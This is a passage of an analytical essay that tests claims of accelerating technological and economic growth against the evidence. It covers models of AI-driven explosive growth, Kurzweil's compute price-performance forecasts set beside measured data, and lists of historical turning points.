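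In the richest countries, the acceleration stopped earlier. Tom Davidson noted in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that output per person in the United States had grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. He attributed this steady growth to the demographic transition, which broke the feedback loop between people and ideas around 1880.

Growth then depended on the number of researchers. A common model of research is

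growth rate of technology = c × S / A^β

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth in A can stay constant only if S rises fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, and then technology grows at the growth rate of S divided by β. Roodman cites an estimate of 3.1 for β in the United States. With that value, research effort that grows by 4% a year produces technological growth of only 1.3% a year.

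On this account, the steady growth of the 20th century was temporary, because the number of researchers can't keep growing faster than the population. Davidson gives this explanation of recent growth a probability of about 75% and concludes that growth will slow during this century unless something else takes over research. The explanation doesn't fit the evidence perfectly, since Roodman observes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, with no comparable fall in the growth of income per person.

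### Machines as the missing researchers

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. If machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, more output would fund more machines, which would produce more ideas and more output. Labour would then grow with output again, as it did before 1880. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

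Economists often object that ideas are getting harder to find. With full automation, this would slow the explosion without preventing it. Suppose machines, K, do all the work in both production and research, and the economy reinvests a fixed share i of its output:

dK/dt = iAK and dA/dt = cKA^(1−β)

Dividing the second equation by the first shows that A^(1+β) eventually rises in proportion to K. With β at 3.1, A is then proportional to K^0.24. The first equation becomes

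dK/dt ∝ K^1.24

which is hyperbolic. A higher β brings the exponent closer to 1 but never down to it. Real machines take time to build and need energy and materials, so growth would not reach infinity, but it could become very fast before those limits applied.

Davidson put the chance that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then do so at more than one-third. Together these imply a chance of at least 10%, and his best guess was about 30%. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that the first figure now looks low. The second depends on obstacles outside AI, about which there is much less evidence.

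The economists in the survey he cites were far more sceptical. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the only growth figures in the survey were from the 20th century, and it had no questions about AI.

#### Tasks that resist automation

Much of the economists' doubt is about whether a single technology could improve everything. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, gives the example of free electricity. Customers pay mostly for delivery, so even if generating power cost nothing, the economy would gain little at first. He concludes that no single technology is likely to bring very fast growth, because it would have to improve even the worst investment that anyone still makes.

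Suppose 90% of tasks become fully automatic and 10% still need people, and that the tasks combine so that

output = 1 / (0.9/x + 0.1/y)

where x is productivity in the automated tasks, y is productivity in the rest, and both start at 1. Doubling x raises output by 82%. Making x infinite raises it only tenfold, because people then spend all their time on the remaining tasks. Spread over 50 years, a tenfold rise adds less than 5 percentage points to annual growth. Squeezed into nine years, it would come close to Davidson's 30%. Resistant tasks therefore limit how far an explosion can go, but not how fast it is while it lasts.

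Recent models differ mainly over these tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use American data to fit a model with such weak links. Automation speeds up growth, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040, and about 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) considers the opposite case, in which computers can do all valuable work. The economy then automates every task that would hold growth back, and output grows as fast as computing power does. In his model, full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the supply of computing power also grows explosively.

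Davidson grants that a few essential tasks could prevent explosive growth if they are not automated, for example because people want a human carer. He replies that firms would have a huge incentive to automate such tasks or reorganise work around them, and that success in one country would be enough.

### Signs of an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence that machines were already replacing other inputs. He starts from the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily producers can swap one input for another when their relative prices change. If it is above 1 for computers and labour, computing takes over a growing share of production as it gets cheaper, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits growth, and further progress in computing eventually makes little difference.

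In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially in this model, so output grows doubly exponentially but stays finite at every date. Nordhaus counts growth of more than 20% a year as a singularity. Wages also rise steeply, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

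He applied six tests to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | ambiguous, close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | no, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | no |
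| Information technology is a growing share of capital | yes, slowly |
| Productivity is surging outside the computer industry, where official figures might have missed computing's contribution | no |

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trends until they reached about 80%, the level at which growth takes off in the simulation. Capital's share of income would reach that level around 2100, and information technology's share of capital would take more than a century. A 2021 version of the study, which Davidson summarises, had seven tests. Five gave evidence against a singularity, and the other two suggested a date around 2100.

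These results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in the mid-2010s. The projected dates are much less reliable, because Nordhaus extended the trends at their past rates. In the model he was testing, capital's share rises slowly at first and then quickly, so his method would put a real singularity too late. The data also end before companies began spending heavily on the present generation of AI.

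## Computing power

Computing is the best-known example of stacked S-curves, and most accounts of it start with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. According to *The Moore's Law update for 128 years* (2024), Moore never gave the popular figure of 18 months, which blends the two predictions. Burg and colleagues found that growth in transistors per chip, Moore's own measure, slowed at Fairchild and Intel from doubling every 14 months to doubling every 25 months, and that this growth came partly from larger chips.

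Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 machines from across the 20th century. He used this measure because people who buy computers want calculations, not transistors. The machines belonged to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law covers. According to Kurzweil, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

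He called the general principle the *law of accelerating returns*. Each stage of technology provides better tools for making the next, much as in Holton's earlier account of physics, and success also attracts more money. New paradigms then keep exponential growth going as old ones flatten. In a talk published by Edge, he described how engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. Transistors were already used in radios and other small markets, so a successor was ready. He added that when people can see a paradigm ending, they put more effort into finding the next one.

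That is a plausible reason for successors to arrive on time, but it doesn't guarantee they will. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it as the sixth paradigm. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but most processors still have essentially one layer of transistors.

Kurzweil argued that technology draws on the growing power of its own tools and on the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions, and that neither resource is close to a limit. He was answering the objection that every exponential trend eventually runs out of resources, as rabbits do in a new habitat. He accepted that matter and energy set a maximum, but thought it would not become an issue for a couple of centuries.

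His own forecasts make that look optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second by about 2049. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each calculation erased only one bit, the $1,000 machine would draw over 500 kilowatts, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour a day's electricity would cost more than the machine. Computers that don't erase information could avoid this limit, but a commenter on *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a LessWrong post defending Kurzweil's curve, points out that they would need more steps and more space for the same work.

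### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's model has three quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computing. In the first version, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. To explain why the doubling time had shrunk, he added spending that grows exponentially at a rate g:

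N = N₀e^(gt) and dW/dt = c₂NV

The percentage growth rate of W is now c₁c₂N₀e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂N₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is doubly exponential, so the assumptions do lead to the kind of growth that Kurzweil claimed.

The formula he printed in 2001 does not. It reads

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

where Ca, Cb, Cc and Cd are constants. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so this equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). The exponent grows only with the square of time, so the percentage growth rate rises in a straight line, as in Ord's monthly example, instead of exponentially. Kurzweil gave the correct doubly exponential solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

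All the acceleration in the model comes from its assumption that spending grows exponentially. If spending is constant, computing power grows at a constant exponential rate. Paradigms and S-curves don't appear in the equations, so the model can't show that paradigm shifts cause computing to speed up.

Kurzweil also didn't test the model's prediction that the growth rate of V, which equals c₁c₂N, should rise in proportion to spending. In the formula he fitted to the 20th-century data, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, so spending on computing should have risen by only 1.2% a year. It rose much faster. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that manufacturers made 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. These are numbers of machines rather than dollar amounts, but prices can't have fallen enough to cancel a hundredfold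 rise.

The simplest fix is to assume that each improvement costs more than the last. Chip-making provides good evidence for this. *The real cost of sequencing* reports that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. But if difficulty rises as fast as spending, the two cancel out and growth is only exponential. Faster-than-exponential growth therefore requires spending to rise faster than difficulty, and nothing in the equations suggests that it will.

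Kurzweil also considered hyperbolic growth, but rejected it in the 2005 appendix because matter and energy seem to be finite and because the data so far matched a doubly exponential curve. The first reason justifies expecting growth to stay finite at every date, but it doesn't favour the doubly exponential curve in particular, since that curve also eventually exceeds any physical limit.

### What $1,000 buys

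Kurzweil's fitted formula for calculations per second per $1,000 is

CPS/$1K = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Kurzweil's 2001 formula for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys gives about 10⁻⁵ for 1900, 1 for 1950, 10^9.4 for 2000, 10¹⁶ for 2023 and 10¹⁷ for 2026. He estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so he expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one brain around 2023.

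Comparing this with present hardware requires deciding what counts as a calculation. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counted the simpler calculations used in neural networks instead of conventional ones. He thought they would be at least 100 times cheaper, and he estimated that the switch was worth about six years of progress. The nearest modern equivalent is an operation on 8-bit numbers, which AI chips perform in special circuits.

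Epoch AI measures AI chips in bit-operations (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number), so that a chip doesn't score higher merely for using shorter numbers. Dividing by eight gives 8-bit operations, which the table compares with the formula. The figures for the RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, come from a comment on the LessWrong post.

| Hardware | Date | 8-bit operations per second per $1,000 | Formula | Shortfall |
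|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip sold | early 2023 | 7 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 170 times |
| RTX 4090 | early 2023 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 30 times |
| Average AI chip sold | late 2025 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 570 times |
| Google's TPU v6e | late 2025 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 220 times |

The best chips are probably the fairer comparison. STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's optimistic prognosis for technology* (2024) explains that the dots on Kurzweil's chart are the price-performance leaders of their day. By late 2025, even the best chips were about 220 times below the formula's value.

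If Kurzweil's constant dollars are those of about 2000, his $1,000 equals nearly $1,900 in 2025, which roughly halves the shortfalls. Other details would make them larger. The prices cover only the chip and its card, whereas he plotted whole machines. The TPU price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. All the chip speeds are theoretical maximums that real programs rarely reach.

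Specialised hardware now exists, so the saving for neural networks no longer has to be assumed. The RTX 4090 performs about 83 trillion conventional 32-bit operations per second and 661 trillion 8-bit ones, an eightfold gain rather than the hundredfold one the forecast allows. Applying the hundredfold allowance could make the forecast look much better. AMD's RX 7600, another graphics card, offered about 8 × 10¹³ conventional 32-bit operations per second per $1,000 in 2023, and 100 times that is 8 × 10¹⁵, close to the formula's result.

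*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* nevertheless found Kurzweil's trend "essentially unabated" in 2023. It added the RX 7600 to his graph at its conventional speed, unadjusted, and judged by eye that the card lay on the trend. Kurzweil's printed formula gives a value about 135 times higher than the card's for that year. The post projected that computing would become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030 if the super-exponential curve held, and 10 times cheaper if growth were only exponential. Growth has so far been much closer to the exponential projection. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the performance per dollar of the average AI chip rose 2.5-fold, while Kurzweil's formula rises more than eightfold.

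According to the post, chips could also get cheaper through lower profit margins as well as better engineering. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has some room to cut prices because it charges far more than its chips cost to make. However, a company can give up its profit margin only once, so price cuts can shift the curve but can't keep making it steeper.

The main text of *The Singularity Is Near* forecasts 10¹⁷ calculations per second per $1,000 in the early 2030s, several years later than the book's formula does, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes. As of late 2025, the best chips were nearly eight doublings short of that level. At their recent pace, they would reach it in about 2039.

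### A doubling time that shrank and then grew

One bad decade could have caused the shortfall. Testing whether the doubling time kept shrinking requires a longer series that doesn't rely on Kurzweil's choice of machines.

Nordhaus compiled data on 253 devices, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. He measured how long early machines took to add numbers and how long later ones took to run standard sets of programs, then linked the measures into one index. Errors in the links could easily build up over a trillionfold improvement, so a colleague checked the index by having a modern computer do a trillion simple additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as hand calculation, close to the index's figure of 4.1 × 10¹¹.

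Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell about seven-trillionfold between 1850 and 2006, with a sharp break in the trend around 1944. Before 1945 the cost fell by only 0.6% a year, a rate he couldn't distinguish from zero. That is much slower than Kurzweil's three-year doubling time between 1910 and 1950. One reason may be that Nordhaus included running costs, which were large for machines that needed a human operator. His early data are also poor, with reliable prices and speeds for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940.

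Still, other evidence suggests that calculating machines had not improved much by 1946. That year, the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan competed against a Japanese abacus champion in Tokyo. The abacus champion added columns of numbers in an average of 75 seconds, against 120 for the calculator, and won four of the five contests.

The next table compares the doubling times implied by Kurzweil's formula with those that Nordhaus and Epoch AI measured. The figures for 2006–2021 are from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a study of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on. The lower figure is for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used, and the higher one is for the best GPUs available at each date.

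| Period | Kurzweil's formula (years) | Measured (years) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1945 | 2.9 (from 1910) | over 100 | Nordhaus |
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 | 1.5 | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 | 3.2 | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 | 0.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Nordhaus |
| 2006–2021 | 1.0 | 2.1 to 3.0 | Epoch AI |
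| 2023–2025 | 0.9 | 1.7 | Epoch AI |

The measured doubling time of computing power shrank abruptly in the 1940s and again in the mid-1980s. It lengthened between those dates, for reasons Nordhaus couldn't establish, and since the mid-2000s it has been longer than it was in the 1990s. Two speed-ups and two slowdowns are difficult to describe as one accelerating curve.

Kurzweil was right about much of this period. Nordhaus's figures improve by a factor of about 10^12.4 between 1945 and 2006, more than the formula's 10^11.5. The one-year doubling time Kurzweil reported in 2001 was also accurate. But he mistook two unusually fast decades for the latest stretch of a permanent acceleration.

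Part of the later slowdown happened because clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s. For decades before that, smaller transistors had also switched faster, so chips gained speed as well as complexity. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law alone would imply. Clock speeds stopped rising because faster chips ran too hot, and designers had to rely on doing more operations at once. GPUs do this very well for neural networks, but they haven't restored the doubling times of the 1990s.

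The most recent figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar barely changed from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The second half of the data alone would fit Kurzweil's one-year doubling time. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016. That is again a doubling about every 1.7 years, whereas Kurzweil's formula gives a nearly 800-fold increase over the same nine years.

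#### Six more series

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reported statistical support for acceleration before the later slowdown was clear. It studied six series, covering data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each with and without adjustment for cost. Five of them went back to the 19th century. The series included only record-setting technologies, so they gave the envelope directly.

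In effect, they fitted the equation dA/dt = kA^r and estimated r from the data. In all six series r was significantly above 1, so they could reject simple exponential growth. Unlike Hanson's comparison of curves for world output, their test allowed for errors that carry over from one data point to the next.

They then compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's doubly exponential curve and with two exponentials joined at a single break. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the joined exponentials did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the doubly exponential curve did worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to decide between the curves. The hyperbolas' singularity dates were also too uncertain to be useful.

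These series therefore show that information technology sped up at some point, and Nordhaus's break in the 1940s would be enough to explain that. They don't show that the acceleration was continuous. The data come from a collection published in 2006, so they don't cover the slower years since. Neither the two steadily accelerating curves nor the joined exponentials, which have only one break, would have predicted the slowdown. Nagy and colleagues anticipated this problem when they asked how anyone who allows two trends could know that no more will follow.

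*The Moore's Law update for 128 years*, an investor's extension of Kurzweil's chart, describes a 10²¹-fold improvement in computing per dollar. That is an average of one doubling every 1.8 years, almost the same as the present pace. If the chart's figures for early machines are reliable, computing per dollar has grown at about the same average rate for over a century, with fast and slow periods along the way. If Nordhaus's early figures are better, it grew very slowly until the 1940s and has grown quickly since. The doubling time is not still shrinking in either case.

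### Do single paradigms follow S-curves?

Kurzweil's evidence for the S-curves themselves came mostly from looking at charts on which communications technologies appeared to rise, level off and rise again. Forecasters had long assumed a similar pattern, but few had checked it against data on many technologies.

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed the performance of 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Some earlier definitions had been circular, so they defined each technology by its scientific principle rather than its effect on the market. The results contradicted a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, and then stayed flat again.

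They also tested the standard account of how one technology overtakes another, in which the new technology starts out worse, passes the old one once and stays ahead. In their data, the paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times or not at all. An old technology that seemed to have reached its limit could therefore still jump ahead of its supposed successor.

Some of this unevenness comes from the way people measure performance. A record stays flat until somebody breaks it, so any series of best products will contain steps. But in a 2012 follow-up, Sood, Tellis and two colleagues found that the steps were useful for prediction. They compared forecasting models on 25 technologies in six markets, and a model of jumps separated by waits did better than smooth curves such as the Gompertz curve.

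The six waves that Burg and colleagues found in Intel's chips fit this description quite well. They all belong to one of Kurzweil's paradigms, the integrated circuit, and density rose quickly during only about two-thirds of the period. The chip industry used Moore's law to plan its research, according to *The real cost of sequencing*, so the trend may be regular partly because companies followed a shared schedule. Kurzweil considered this explanation but thought the trend had a deeper cause.

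When a computing technology improves in steps rather than along an S-curve, it is harder to tell when it has reached its limit, although this doesn't undermine the overall curve formed by successive technologies. A plateau could be the technology's ceiling or a pause before its next jump, so a forecaster may wait for a successor to bring gains that the existing technology will bring itself.

The dates of the paradigms are a further problem for the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil wrote that the time between paradigm shifts across all technology was halving every decade. In Nordhaus's list, relay computers date from 1939 to 1944, vacuum-tube machines from 1942 to 1961, transistor machines from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors from 1971 on. Microprocessors have now lasted 55 years, longer than relays, tubes and separate transistors combined.

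*The Moore's Law update for 128 years* uses coloured dots to show the lead passing within that period from ordinary processors to GPUs and then to chips designed specifically for AI. One could call these important changes new paradigms, but all three kinds of chip are integrated circuits, which Kurzweil counted as a single paradigm.

Even in Kurzweil's own fit, computing power per dollar accelerates much more slowly than it would if its doubling time halved every decade. Its growth rate takes about 57 years to double. If the three-year doubling time he gave for 1930 had halved every decade, it would have been about nine days by 2000.

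### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The computing power devoted to AI has grown much faster than price-performance, because companies have also spent much more. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, from about $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The computing power bought each quarter therefore rose about 40-fold. Measured in doublings, three-quarters of that growth came from spending.

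The same pattern appears in the largest machines. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months, which implies that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.4 years. The nine-month figure measures total performance rather than performance per dollar, so it does not continue Kurzweil's sequence of doubling times of three years, two years and one.

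Total computing power matters more than price-performance for some questions, such as how large an AI system a company can train. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while Kurzweil's formula for price-performance rises a little over twofold a year. Kurzweil also included growing budgets in his model, so growth in total computing power is arguably closer to what he meant by accelerating returns.

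The combined growth isn't clearly accelerating either. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the AI computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Some individual buyers are still expanding faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

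Growth through spending has a nearer limit than growth through better chips, for the same reason Price gave for science as a whole. Spending on AI chips has grown by about 75% a year since early 2024. If that continued, annual spending would exceed the world's annual economic output before 2040, unless the computers had by then made the world economy grow much faster.

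## Lists of turning points in evolution and history

The computing record covers little more than a century. Several writers have looked for the same acceleration over billions of years by listing turning points, from the origin of life to the internet, and measuring the time between them.

The usual chart plots each event as a point, with how long ago it happened on the horizontal axis and the gap before the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic. If the points fall along a straight line that slopes down towards the present, turning points have been arriving at shorter and shorter intervals.

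Kurzweil (2005) presents a chart of this kind early in *The Singularity Is Near*. One of its first gaps, from the origin of life to complex cells, lasts two billion years, and one of its last, from the personal computer to the World Wide Web, lasts 14 years. He grants that he chose the events himself but argues that the line doesn't depend on his choice. A second chart combines 15 lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and shows the same trend as a thicker band.

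At both ends of Kurzweil's line, the gap before the next event is roughly half of the time between the event and the present. Events spaced this way would fall 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on. This is hyperbolic growth, although Kurzweil describes order and complexity in these charts as growing exponentially. Taken literally, the line puts the singularity on the day he drew the chart, which the chart can't show because a logarithmic axis has no zero.

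### Modis's canonical milestones

Most of Kurzweil's lists came from Modis. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, gathered 13 lists containing 302 dates and sorted the dates into time buckets, which were wider for earlier periods and chosen so that each would hold one cluster of events. From the clusters he derived 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to a joint milestone for the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

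Modis wanted to measure how much change each milestone brought. He defined a milestone's importance as

importance = change × time until the next milestone

and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The change is then proportional to 1 divided by the gap. The cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor came 45 years before the internet, while the Renaissance came 316 years before the industrial revolution, so the nuclear cluster counts as seven times as much change. This measure contains no information except the dates. If the transistor was in fact less important than the printing press, the method can't detect it.

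The buckets are also a problem because, if each is wider than the next by a similar factor and supplies one milestone, the gaps between milestones will shrink by roughly that factor. Modis replies that the clusters were already visible on ordinary graphs with buckets of various sizes. That may be true, but he still decided how finely to divide the clusters.

He also saw a stack of S-curves in the data, because the rate of change seemed to climb in seven steps. The latest step began with the Renaissance, was steepest around the time of the steam engine and levelled off with modern physics. He drew the curves by eye because there were too few points to fit them, so they add little evidence for stacking.

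### Two forecasts from the same dates

Modis fitted two curves to the change per milestone. In the first, change rises exponentially with each milestone, so each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the last. This growth is hyperbolic when measured in years. The second curve is the bell-shaped growth rate of a single large S-curve, in which gaps shrink until a midpoint, about 1990 in his fit, and then lengthen. He preferred the second curve, which fits his view that all natural growth follows S-curves.

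| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

These dates come from his later papers. In the 2002 paper, he gave the first three S-curve dates as 2038, 2083 and 2152 because he counted forward from 2000 instead of from the internet in 1995.

Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the S-curve and 30% for the exponential. These percentages measure how well each curve fits the data, not the odds that it is right. If the exponential were true, the data would miss it by at least this much about 30% of the time, so both curves fit acceptably. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise describes the data as either the first half of an S-curve or a sequence leading to a singularity.

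The forecasts have done more to separate the S-curve from the exponential. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, observed that none of the five milestones due by 2021 had appeared. He then expected the next in about 2033 and suggested it might be a cluster of advances that included AI. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, instead counted AI as a milestone that had arrived in 2023. That is ten years before the S-curve's date and 14 years after the exponential's, so the S-curve's forecast was somewhat closer, but the gap before this milestone was much shorter than it had forecast.

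The S-curve, refitted to a shorter list of 14 milestones that starts with the control of fire and adds AI, places the next milestones around 2050, 2085–2092 and 2142–2163. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) repeats the 2050 forecast and suggests that this milestone may combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

The forecast slowdown depends on very few dates. Modis says the curve bends away from an exponential only from the Renaissance onwards. In his list of major milestones, the gaps since then are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The main sign of a slowdown is that the second 46-year gap, from nuclear energy to the internet, was no shorter than the first. Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer in that gap, 14 years before the web. Adding it changes the sequence to 287, 103, 46, 32, 14 and 28. Change then accelerates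 until the internet and slows sharply afterwards.

Modis also includes social media in the AI milestone of 2023. If social media were a separate milestone, dated to about 2006, it would have come only 11 years after the internet and close to 2009, the date given by the exponential forecast. Modis dismissed a suggestion that Facebook mattered as much as the internet, and many people would agree with him. But whether his forecast succeeded depends on judgements like this, which he makes himself.

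One of his two further reasons to expect a decline is an analogy with stirring cream into coffee. The separate liquids and the final mixture are simple to describe, but the swirls in between are complex. He argues that complexity in human society will likewise rise and fall as disorder grows. This pattern occurs in a closed system, but the Earth receives constant energy from the Sun, so the analogy gives little reason to expect a peak in any particular century.

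The other is that his complexity curve lags the yearly increase in world population by about 25 years, roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and contribute. But any two curves with a single peak will line up after some delay, and Modis accepts that the match proves nothing about causes.

### Hyperbolas that end in the 2020s

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov worked from a separate list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. He plotted the number of turning points per year instead of the years between them. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis by Andrey Korotayev, notes that the resulting curve is a mirror image of Kurzweil's.

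A hyperbola fits both lists well. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, quote the published results, where t is the year and ρ the number of milestones per year:

- Modis's list: ρ = 2.054 / (2029 − t)
- Panov's list: ρ = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

In both formulas, each gap between milestones takes up about half of the time left before the singularity. Starting from the internet in 1995, the first formula puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before 2029. Modis counts one milestone since the internet. Someone with a more generous standard could probably find four, but each would have to be as important as the printing press or the steam engine.

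According to Bellina and colleagues, Korotayev's work treats such a date as a sign that growth must slow before then. That makes the forecast much harder to refute, since neither a slowdown nor continued acceleration up to the late 2020s would count against it.

The acceleration also doesn't go back to the Big Bang. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that the growth of complexity was slowing for the first few billion years. Modis proposed a single law for the whole history of the universe, but his list puts the Big Bang, quarks, protons and the first atoms in one milestone. If they were listed separately, the gaps between them would grow from fractions of a second to hundreds of thousands of years.

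### A straight line from memory alone

People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past. Last year's elections and last century's wars seem worth listing, but few people can name anything that happened in the 31st century BC. A list of memorable events will therefore be denser near the present even if events happen at a constant rate.

Suppose one important event has happened every year, so nothing has accelerated. A historian with room for only a few picks events that are each half as far from the present as the one before.

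| Event on the list (years ago) | Gap to the next one listed (years) | Equally important events left out |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 3,199 |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 799 |
| 800 | 400 | 399 |
| 400 | 200 | 199 |
| 200 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 | 50 | 49 |

On logarithmic axes these gaps form a straight line, much as in Kurzweil's chart, with each gap half of the time before the present. A historian who used the same rule in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line and concluded that history was converging on that year.

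The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this objection to a pattern he had found himself. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Writing appeared 64 lifetimes before that date, Chinese printing 16, the first steam engines 4 and the first commercial computers 1. Over 40,000 years, each halving of the distance to 2040 gives the date of a major development, to within about 10%.

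Schmidhuber then warns against taking this too seriously. He was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence, so he might have picked events that fit. He imagines a historian in 1525 who notices that Western printing began around 1444, that Europeans reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation followed 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would converge in 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that people and history books may give equal space to periods that double in length the further back they go, which is the same rule the table follows.

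Modis had raised the same possibility in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. He later said he included the afterthought over the editor's vehement objections. In his 2025 paper, he responds that the list contains only events of the highest importance, which people are unlikely to forget. His forecast also depends mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, and he considers that period too short for much forgetting.

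The second answer is weak, because Schmidhuber's historian needed only 81 years of memory to find a convergence. But the objection weakens Modis's argument less than Kurzweil's. Fading memory makes the gaps seem to shrink, so it can't explain why they would stop shrinking. A delay in recognising recent milestones could explain that, but Modis thinks this is unlikely, since people recognised the importance of the internet and AI almost at once.

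### How independent are the lists?

The defenders' best reply to charges of bias is that many people drew up lists independently and got the same line. The appendix to Modis's 2002 paper prints all 13 of his lists, so readers can check how independent they were.

Kurzweil's 15 lists are the 13 in Modis's set, another list by Modis, and one by Richard Coren, the author of a book on evolution. Modis also wrote one of the 13, and says the other 12 influenced it. Two others come from a single volume on a 1991 symposium. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied his events without dates, and Modis added the dates. Modis also assigned the precise years for Sagan's list and for the one from the American Museum of Natural History.

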